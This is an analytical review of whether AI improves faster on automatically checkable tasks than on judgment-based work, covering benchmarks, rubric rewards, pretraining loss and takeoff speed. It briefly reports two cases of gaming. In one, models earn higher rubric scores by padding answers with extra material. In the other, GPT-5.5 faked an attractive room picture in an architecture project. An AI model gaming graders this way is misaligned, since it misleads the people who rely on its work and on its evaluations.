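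WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best even though a program scores every answer. In one of its 17 tasks, for example, a model writes a program to recognize shapes among random points, and the grader compares the program's answers with hidden labels. Epoch AI suggests that the trend may be steady because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. A break in the trend is also hard to detect because only about a year of data comes from before reasoning models.

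*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons on these tasks doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with no visible change in that rate. These figures rely on language models' estimates of how long the tasks would take humans. The benchmark developer's own guesses for three tasks were three to eight times lower, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths.

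WeirdML's developer also tested part of Epoch AI's explanation by letting two models work as agents, which could explore the training data and try out programs on it before using any of their five submissions. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 76.4% to 87.9%, and GPT-5.5's from 84.9% to 88.3%. The best scores that any model has achieved on each task average 92.3%, so the freer setup closed about 70% of the gap for Opus 4.7 and almost half of it for GPT-5.5. The restrictions had clearly held scores down, and the gain fits Greenblatt's view that models benefit most from checks they can run themselves. But nobody ran older models this way, so the test doesn't show whether the trend would have steepened without the restrictions.

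Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that show faster progress focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which AI companies have targeted and where machines can easily check answers. Progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

### An earlier comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks and, by a different method, for Tesla's self-driving software. On mathematics contests, science questions and programming, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's software grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or about 1.5-fold annual growth, compared with eightfold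 for a doubling time of four months.

The fiftyfold gap in computer use equals about 23 months of progress, or 5.6 doublings at four months each. A lack of automatic checking can't explain the gap, because programs score these tasks too. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use tests, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failed examples examined.

Many of the estimates are rough. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks. It also found that a time horizon makes little sense for some work. For example, models correctly answered well over half of the questions about hour-long videos, but a video's length hardly affected how hard the questions were.

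METR does not seem to have updated the comparison. Its page of current horizons still refers readers to it, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still quotes its figures for computer use. Scores on OSWorld have risen a lot since the comparison. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gave the best score in May 2025 as 42.5% and expected it to pass 85% by the end of the year. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 78.7% in April 2026 on a revised version of the test. Progress was slower than Ho expected, but this score is above the 72% that people scored on the original version.

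### Documents, freelance projects and advice

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers professional work such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or writing up an insurance investigation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the average task at seven hours of human work. According to Epoch AI, a specialist in the field compares the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks a winner or declares a tie.

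Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar* reports that GPT-4o's work was at least as good as the professional's 13.7% of the time, compared with just over 40% for the strongest version of GPT-5. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, and OpenAI gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April. The benchmark's paper, *GDPval* (2026), described progress as roughly linear, but later models improved faster. Scores rose by about 26 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and by about 45 in the next eight. The pace roughly tripled, which is similar to the speed-up Epoch AI found in checkable work. However, OpenAI released stronger models than GPT-4o before GPT-5, so part of the earlier rise may have been just as steep.

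The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, including animations, architectural drawings and musical arrangements, which took professionals an average of 29 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Some of the gain came from better conditions. Brand and Burnham note that the first models had one hour per project, while the newest had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize drafts. But the models clearly improved too. Claude Fable 5's 15.8% was almost double the 8.3% that Claude Opus 4.8 scored in a similar setup, though Opus 4.8 had a third of the budget.

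The project's researchers also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. It then gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, more than twice the score from human judges, and gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from humans, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a room, and a judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model. Checking such work takes many of the same skills as doing it, so an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the AI it grades.

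For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of AI answers, made by people with experience of the work. Their tasks include much more writing and advice, in fields from social services to law. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' answers were usable without edits 60% of the time in spring 2024 and 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

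This survey is an unusually direct test of the claim that checkable fields improve faster, because people judged every field in the same way. Across all models, the success rate was 55.6% in computing and mathematics, almost the same as in management (56.0%) and lower than in community and social services (61.5%). Law was lowest at 49.8%. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most fields, which counts against the claim. But models had to answer in at most 700 words, and the raters read the answers instead of running them. A programming model therefore couldn't benefit from hours of testing and repair, which is where an automatic checker helps most.

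### How fast is fast?

Success rates on different tests are hard to compare, because a test's designers decide how difficult it is. The top score in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which uses professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, is 45.9%, far below GPT-5.5's score on GDPval. This doesn't mean that checkable work is harder for AI. Rates of improvement are more informative, particularly in log-odds:

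log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate. A rise from 50% to 73% adds one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. In METR's curve, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 units on a task of any length, so a horizon that doubles every four months adds about 1.8 units a year.

| Test | Who scores it | Period | Change | Log-odds gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Machine | April to September 2026 | 35% to 98% | more than 10 |
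| METR's software tasks | Machine | 2024 to 2025 | Horizon doubling every 4 months | 1.8 |
| OSWorld | Machine | May 2025 to April 2026 | 42.5% to 78.7% | 1.7 |
| GDPval | Professionals | May 2024 to April 2026 | 13.7% to 84.9% | 1.8 |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | Under a year, to mid-2026 | 2.5% to 15.8% | at least 2 |
| Mertens and colleagues' survey | Experienced workers | Spring 2024 to autumn 2025 | 60% to 70% | 0.35 |

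FrontierMath Tier 4 has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The 98% score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which used a revised version of the test. Near 100%, a single problem can also change the log-odds a lot. But even with a score of 90%, mathematics would have improved by nearly seven units a year, much faster than anything else in the table.

Apart from the mathematics results, the table gives little support to the claim that checkable domains improve faster. Scores based on professionals' judgments on GDPval rose as quickly as automatically graded scores on software and computer use. Scores on the freelance projects rose at least as quickly, though some of that gain came from changes in the test's setup. Only the survey shows the slow progress that the claim predicts for work judged by humans.

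The survey's rate may be low partly because raters, like METR's software maintainers, sometimes reject good work. If raters in the survey would have rejected 15% of perfect answers, the best possible score would be 85%, and measuring progress toward that limit would raise the rate from 0.35 to 0.53, still far below the others. The gap would also narrow with the shallower slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, because METR's rate would fall from 1.8 to about 1. The survey also ended in 2025, before the fastest gains on GDPval.

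These rates also affect how sudden progress looks to someone doing a particular job. At 1.8 units a year, AI would go from succeeding on a task 10% of the time to 90% in about two and a half years, while at 0.35 it would take more than twelve. Mertens and colleagues call the first pattern a crashing wave and the second a rising tide. In their data, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about seven percentage points, and the slope was a quarter as steep as in METR's data.

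They checked two possible explanations for the difference. Removing METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope of METR's trend, and errors in their own task lengths would have to be implausibly large to account for the difference. They think the kind of work may matter more, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers while theirs are open-ended. If so, AI may master an individual checkable task more quickly, but the horizon need not jump.

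The shallow slope also makes the survey's 2.7-month doubling time for horizons misleading. It sounds faster than METR's trend, but each doubling corresponds to only about two percentage points of success. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. Horizons are meaningless on the Remote Labor Index, because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

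### Fast without a checker, slow with one

Checkability and speed don't always go together, as this table shows.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap automatic checker** | Mathematics, programming, computer use | Montezuma's Revenge until 2018, NetHack |
| **No cheap automatic checker** | Translation, image generation, professional documents | Self-driving, choosing drugs that succeed in trials |

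Translation and image generation improved greatly within a few years, although no program can determine exactly whether a translation reads well or a picture is beautiful. Both had a huge supply of examples to learn from. A program can compare a model's translation with a human one word by word, or compare a picture the model has restored from noise with the original. These automatic scores measure resemblance to an example instead of quality. Like other training by imitation, training on them can take a model a long way toward the level of its examples but seldom far past it.

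The two slow cases without a quick, automatic checker have objective outcomes. People can agree on whether a car crashed or whether patients in a trial lived longer. But a trial can take years, and a safe car has to drive a very long way before it fails often enough for anyone to measure its safety. In Wei's terms, these tasks have objective truth but lack speed and scale. A model can't practise on them a million times, and researchers have to wait to learn whether AI is improving at them.

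Professional documents are the reverse of self-driving, since a model can produce thousands of them in a day but people may disagree about which are best. Models got better at writing them quickly, while self-driving improved more slowly. In these cases, being able to make many attempts quickly seems to have mattered more than being able to grade them exactly. But developers can also use rubrics or AI judges to score documents during training, so training may have had an automatic reward even without an exact checker.

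### Money, data and digital work

Programming has several advantages besides its tests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that software happens to meet four conditions that help AI agents succeed, and that other fields meet them unevenly. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) separates some of these advantages by rating job tasks from 1 to 10 on eight scales. The scales cover, among other things, how far experts agree on what counts as success, how cheaply a computer can simulate the work, how often feedback arrives, and whether an AI can do the task through typed commands. Comparing such ratings with measured progress would show which advantages matter most, but the existing evidence allows only rougher comparisons.

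Money and attention also affect how fast a domain improves. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Both benchmarks are scored automatically, so the difference probably comes from the companies' priorities. But money and attention are not enough on their own. Self-driving has attracted huge investment for many years, yet Tesla's software improved slowly.

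The effect of checkability is hard to separate from the effect of developers' attention, because companies have reason to invest where training works best. A checkable field that they neglect would be a useful test. WeirdML comes closest, since it has an automatic scorer but uses conditions that training hasn't emphasized. Models' time horizon on WeirdML still doubled every five months, but the pace of doubling didn't increase. This suggests that progress in a checkable field doesn't accelerate unless developers train for that kind of work, although training on ordinary programming may explain part of the improvement on WeirdML.

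Abundant data helps explain why AI became good at programming and translation early. It explains the faster progress since 2024 less well, because the world's supply of code and mathematics didn't grow sharply that year. Companies did change how they trained their models then, and how much computing the models used to answer questions.

Work on a computer has an advantage over work that needs a body or a laboratory, because AI can practise it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that agents can now make 3D content by writing programs for modelling software and game engines, which turns a visual job into a programming job. But digital tasks can still be hard. Every project in the Remote Labor Index was digital, and the best AI began at 2.5%.

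Missing information may limit AI's automation of everyday work more than a lack of automatic checkers does. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho asks why AI hasn't automated email, when most messages take far less than an hour to write. An AI can write a polite reply in seconds, but it may lack information such as what the two people discussed over lunch or which job offers the recipient would consider. Benchmarks avoid this problem by supplying everything a model needs. AI can therefore improve quickly on a field's tests while the work changes little, whether or not a machine can check the results.

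### The work that nobody measures

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents with American occupations. Most fell under computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and law 0.3%, although 88% of the work in management and 70% in law is digital. They conclude that benchmark designers favour work that is easy to specify and verify. METR makes a similar point about its nine benchmarks, and adds that people may choose benchmark subjects where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common well-paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that are mostly missing from those benchmarks.

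Human grading only partly solves this problem. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that an evaluator can judge by looking or listening. Mertens and colleagues left out tasks that require opening files or holding repeated conversations, and kept only those where AI seemed likely to save at least 10% of a worker's time. No benchmark here tests whether a manager's decision was right five years later. The human-graded work in this comparison is therefore probably easier to judge than most, so the log-odds could understate the real gap between checkable and uncheckable work.

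Human grading also produces few data points, which makes jumps hard to detect. The Remote Labor Index's chart contains eight models. Fable 5 nearly doubled the previous best score, but with so few earlier results, nobody can tell whether it broke from the trend or continued it.

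## Do gains on checkable tasks spread to tasks without a checker?

Benchmarks cover little of the work in management, law or nursing, so they can't show whether AI is improving there as fast as in programming. Progress could reach these fields in at least three ways. Skills that a model learns on checkable tasks might transfer to other work. Developers might build substitute checkers, such as a second model that grades answers against a list of criteria. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, might make models better at every kind of work at once.

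Simple arithmetic shows how these would affect the gap. Suppose training on checkable tasks adds g units of ability a year in those domains, and a share r of that gain carries over to other work. Substitute checkers add s units a year to the other work, and pretraining adds the same amount to both. Then

growth of the gap per year = (1 − r) × g − s

Pretraining doesn't change the gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks because it adds equally to both. If half of g, the yearly gain from training on checkable tasks, transfers and there are no substitute checkers, the gap still widens by half of g every year. Even complete transfer would only stop the gap from growing. Test scores might still converge because they can't exceed 100%, but by then the tests would no longer measure the gap.

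### From mathematics to other work

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) began by surveying more than 20 open-weight models that scored highly on recent mathematics tests. The researchers tested them on science questions, programming, planning and logic, and on tasks that need less reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. They also devised a "transferability index" to measure how far gains in mathematics carried over.

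Gains on checkable tasks spread to other tasks in some models but not others. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently did better than models trained to imitate worked solutions, regardless of size, architecture or training data. The researchers found the same difference when they trained models only on mathematics questions.

Imitation can also do harm. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, it cut one model's average score on other tests by about half. Reinforcement learning probably does less harm because it trains the model on its own answers, which changes the model less. In Zhang and colleagues' study, training rarely altered the model's choice of the next word. But such a small change may help on other tasks mostly by teaching general habits, such as finishing an answer and avoiding careless mistakes, and is less likely to teach a model what makes a good contract.

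Programs can also mark most of the other tasks in the mathematics study. The study therefore shows that skill can spread from one checkable task to another, which is a weaker claim than that it spreads to legal advice or fiction. A direct test would have lawyers, doctors and editors compare answers from the same model before and after training on mathematics alone, without knowing which were which. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, newer models improved by similar amounts in most fields, but they differed in their pretraining as well as their reinforcement learning, so the survey can't separate transfer from better pretraining.

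Transfer can also be real but small. METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates, describes an experiment in which researchers gave four reasoning models a little extra training in following instructions about how to write out their reasoning. On tasks unlike the training examples, the models' average score for this skill tripled but remained low, rising from 2.9% to 8.8%.

AI companies behave as though transfer is incomplete. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about data Anthropic had just released, reports that the company runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with their own scoring. If training on mathematics improved everything else equally, Anthropic would have little reason to build so many. Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML didn't speed up because training hadn't targeted its unusual conditions.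 If so, gains from training on other tasks didn't fully transfer to WeirdML.

### Turning judgment into points

If skills spread only partly, developers need some way to train on the other work directly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends reinforcement learning beyond verifiable tasks by using rubrics, which break a vague question, such as whether medical advice is good, into smaller ones that a language model can answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health examples for which experts wrote rubrics. The usual procedure goes as follows:

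1. The researchers set some examples aside for testing, in this case 1,000, and train on the other 4,000.
2. The model in training, which had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters here, writes answers to a question.
3. A judge, here the larger model Qwen3-32B, decides which of the rubric's criteria each answer meets.
4. A program combines these verdicts into a single score, a step for which the paper proposes an alternative.
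5. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, as it does with mathematics problems.

HealthBench gives points for things an answer should contain and takes points away for things it should not:

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ total points available

Suppose someone asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language, and it subtracts 8 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that meets only the first two criteria and also incurs the penalty gets 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 of the 20 possible points, or 40%.

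Small changes to the formula affect the scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calculated a version in which an answer earns points for each fault it avoids. The same answer would then score 16 out of 28 (57%), and a blank page would score 8 out of 28 (29%). Scores were higher throughout training under this version because the model mostly avoided the listed faults anyway.

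A judge doesn't have to be very accurate for such training to work. The language-model judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey had a J (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted) of 0.50. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors of that size would slow learning but not stop it. Scores on rubric-graded work have risen with training, as in the Nemotron run on documents, but rubric scores can rise without the answers improving.

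### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

About 90% of the medical rubric items in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* checked that something was present, and 9% checked that something was absent. A model can score well on such a rubric by cramming in material. If all items carry equal points and most of the wanted items are still missing, adding a sentence raises the expected score even when the sentence is several times as likely to commit any given fault as to supply any given wanted item.

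On HealthBench, 76% of items require something to be present and 23% require something to be absent, so the ratio of presence to absence items falls to about three. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* repeated its analysis on HealthBench and found the same patterns, but with smaller effects. That fits the idea that a better balance of items leaves less room for gaming.

A simple model shows when training against a judge stops helping. Treat the judge's score as true quality plus an error, and suppose training favours answers in proportion to their scores. Average quality then rises only while

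spread of quality > −ρ × spread of the judge's errors

The spreads are standard deviations among the model's answers to one question, and ρ is the correlation between an answer's quality and the judge's error. If ρ is zero, training slows down as the answers become more alike but never makes them worse. If the judge tends to overrate bad answers, for instance by rewarding padding, ρ is negative and training makes the answers worse past a certain point. If the judge's errors have a spread of 10 points and ρ is −0.3, quality stops improving once its spread falls to 3 points, even though the judge's scores keep rising.

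Early in training, a model's answers differ a lot in quality, so the judge's mistakes hardly matter. As the model fixes its real faults, those mistakes account for more of the difference between high and low scores. This would explain why DeepSeek used preference rewards only for a short period near the end of its final training stage. How soon the mistakes start to matter will depend on the judge, the rubric and the model.

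Judges can also become less accurate even when no model is trained against them, as the Remote Labor Index's AI judge did when it graded newer models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for ways to detect such failures during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to reduce them by writing rubrics for a whole protocol.

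Another remedy is to give the judge more material, of which Kim distinguishes two kinds. The first is information that the model being trained doesn't have, such as an expert's answer. Kim suspects that OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained their 2025 olympiad models this way, by comparing written proofs with experts' proofs. The second is material that another model produces from the question and the answer being judged, such as a list of criticisms. This can't contain new information about whether the answer is right, but it can save the judge a lot of work.

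The distinction suggests that substitute checkers will do well when the evidence needed to judge the work is in the text itself. For example, criticism from another model can help a judge find a contradiction on page 40 of a contract. But it can't establish whether Wei's diet of bison and broccoli would make people healthier, because that requires a trial.

Developers can also turn part of an informal task into a formal one. Kim describes having a model write tests from plain-language instructions and then search for a program that passes them. A task that is hard to check as a whole may contain easier parts, and an agent could build a check for each one as it works. But a test covers only what its writer thought of, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI changes that had passed the tests. Formalizing part of a task reduces the judgment it needs, but someone has to decide what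 to formalize.

### What falling prediction error measures

Pretraining avoids this problem because the text itself supplies the right answer. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers turn these probabilities into a score, called the loss or log-perplexity:

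loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token contributes 0.69 to the average, where lower is better. At a probability of 0.9, it contributes 0.11.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from this kind of prediction. He also published OpenAI's losses on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed for METR the 13 models in that data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

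GPT-4o gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40%, while GPT-6.2 Astra gives it about 47%. After nine months at the faster rate, the loss was about four and a half years ahead of the earlier trend. That is a much bigger departure than any in METR's time horizons, although it came over several models instead of in one leap. Pass-or-fail scoring can't explain it, because the loss gives partial credit on every token.

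The sevenfold figure may be unreliable for three reasons. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

The speed-up may also be largely a recovery from a delay. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It cites Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, it makes more sense to include the delay when averaging the rate. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell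 by 0.143, or about 0.057 a year, which is a little over a third of METR's recent rate.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year, which is about 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, and comparing a released model with an unreleased one may exaggerate the recent rate. Still, pretraining progress seems to have sped up at both companies, and much of the sevenfold figure may be particular to OpenAI.

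Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The table uses 机器之心's figures for OpenAI's models. The index is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
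| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index.

The link between loss and judgment is even weaker, because loss is averaged over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token report contains one decisive word, "approve" or "reject". If a model's probability of choosing correctly rises from 50% to 90%, the loss on that report falls by only 0.0006. The fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra was more than 200 times as large, and it could in principle have come entirely from more routine words. Predicting what people wrote also includes predicting their bad decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

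Better training data could improve judgment if it contained more examples of good decisions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn even from poor text.

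Patel and Han also repeat Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many such data improvements by training models on different versions of the data and comparing the results. Improvements to pretraining would then be fairly easy to check, even if they also helped with work that is hard to check. But comparing the models requires tests, and Patel and Han used ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Data that a developer selects this way may help least with the abilities that such benchmarks don't measure.

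### Does taste follow pretraining?

Greenblatt uses "taste" and "judgment" to mean making good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. In his Redwood Research post, he suggests that these improve mainly through pretraining or reinforcement learning in the same domain, and that taste doesn't currently transfer well between domains. He guesses that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall. In a field where nobody does reinforcement learning, taste would then improve in three years by only as much as 12 to 18 months of progress at the overall pace.

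An independent estimate fits his guess about speed. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a range from 35% to 75%. That leaves about 48% of the progress associated with lower loss, so pretraining alone would move at roughly half the overall speed, with a range from a quarter to two thirds. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate is also based on benchmark scores, so it doesn't test whether taste in particular comes from pretraining.

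GDPval provides the strongest evidence of faster gains. Its scores, which come from specialists' judgments, rose more than fivefold from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Pro. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pretraining, at least as this loss measures it, therefore can't explain much of the rise in scores. METR's study of software maintainers also found that most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which is close to what Greenblatt means by taste in programming.

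Greenblatt's view allows for such cases, because companies may have trained heavily on professional documents and code. But outsiders rarely know what a company has trained on, so the view is hard to refute. The GDPval result does count against a simpler version of the claim, that models get better at work judged by people only through better pretraining. They can apparently improve without it where developers have enough examples and an adequate judge.

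Greenblatt wrote in the spring that pretraining might progress especially fast in 2026 and quickly remove some of the problems with taste. The loss figures support the idea that pretraining has sped up, but the effect on taste is less certain because METR found no comparable speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to 机器之心. Faster pretraining would also improve checkable work, so taste could improve sooner than Greenblatt expected and still lag just as far behind checkable work.

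OpenAI's older models would allow a cleaner test, because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different amounts of reinforcement learning. If taste comes mainly from pretraining, experts in a field that OpenAI had neglected should find little difference between the three models' judgment. They should also prefer GPT-4.5 to o3, even though GPT-4.5 scores lower on the index.

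## What does the pattern imply for the speed of an AI takeoff?

Taste matters more in AI research than in most other fields because a model that does better AI research, unlike one that gives better legal advice, helps build the next model, which may then be better still at research. This loop could make a takeoff fast. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) focuses on software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into ability. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. The strength of the loop depends on how much of the research AI can speed up, and only some of that research is easy to check automatically.

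### Sorting AI research by how hard it is to check

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt asks which parts of an AI company's work an AI could check for itself with little effort. The table groups his examples.

| How hard to check | Examples |
|---|---|
| Cheap | Writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification, building well-specified internal tools, testing prompts against a cheap benchmark, very small training experiments |
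| Expensive | Optimizing a full-scale training run |
| Needs judgment | Thinking of ideas, setting up experiments, interpreting the results |

The same kind of work can fall into different rows at different scales. An AI can test a faster version of a small experiment by comparing its output with the output of a slower version known to be correct. In a full-scale training run, some changes that save time also alter what the model learns, and measuring the damage takes expensive experiments. Greenblatt isn't sure which row fits the work of building practice environments for reinforcement learning, because flaws in them are hard to spot and nobody knows how much harm a few flawed ones do.

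He concludes that little of today's AI research is both easy to check and possible without new ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research more simply, into implementing experiments and selecting them. They expect AI to automate implementation first, partly because code is easier to evaluate than a choice of experiment.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to estimate how far losing the checker sets an AI back. They imagined an AI that could complete month-long software projects when it had clear instructions and unit tests, and asked how much more progress it would need to do the same projects from a vague description with no tests. Lifland's median was six months of progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic's was three, and a pair of professional forecasters gave about 18. These are guesses about a gap that nobody had measured well, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from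 under one month to 45.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent on work that is easy to check automatically. If AI does that work 100 times faster, the 60 days shrink to 0.6, but the other 40 remain, so the project takes 40.6 days, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. If the easily checked work had filled 90 of the 100 days, the project would take 10.9 days, a speed-up of about nine times.

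| Share of work sped up | That work goes 100 times faster | That work goes 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 |

Speeding up the checkable work 10,000 times rather than 100 times makes almost no difference in the first two rows, but having AI help with more of the work makes a large difference.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that AI doesn't help with the remaining work, and that the mix of work stays the same. The last assumption is the weakest, because researchers can shift their work toward the tasks that AI has sped up. In the 100-day project, if faster programming let the team redesign its experiments so that the other 40 days of work took only 20, the project would take 20.6 days, and the speed-up would be almost five instead of 2.5.

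Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how far such shifts could go. They suppose that AI makes coding about 100 times faster, then list ways a company could get more from the same computing power:

- It could give all its chips to the most important project for a while, since the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- It could run smaller experiments where possible (1.2 to 2 times).
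- It could waste less computing, for instance by catching bugs before a run and stopping failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could test more variables in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).

The factors multiply to 5.8, after a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on a speed-up of five. If the mix of work stayed fixed, coding would have to fill 81% of the time to allow a fivefold speed-up. But multiplying guesses like this can easily overshoot. The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for a more advanced AI, which they thought was too high, so they used 25 instead.

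### Three views of the bottleneck

According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, Wei expects no single fast takeoff because AI improves at very different rates on different tasks. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly concludes that AI does help improve AI, but that this won't produce a fast takeoff.

The formula supports this reasoning when AI research depends on the slow tasks. AI could stay bad at dentistry for decades without delaying the next model. Unevenness within AI research would cause a delay, but only while the slow tasks stayed slow and researchers found no way around them.

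Greenblatt takes a middle position. By default, he expects very high skill at tasks that are easy to check automatically to speed up research moderately, after which companies soon hit some other limit. But if AI became wildly superhuman at those tasks, he thinks research could speed up enormously, for instance by getting major improvements from very small experiments. He imagines an extreme case in which AI does checkable software work a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is no better than today's models at anything else. Even then, he expects progress would accelerate massively, probably by some route that researchers don't currently use, which implies that the mix of work in research isn't fixed.

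He also thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so engineers with mediocre taste who worked very fast would still help a lot. In the spring of 2026, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

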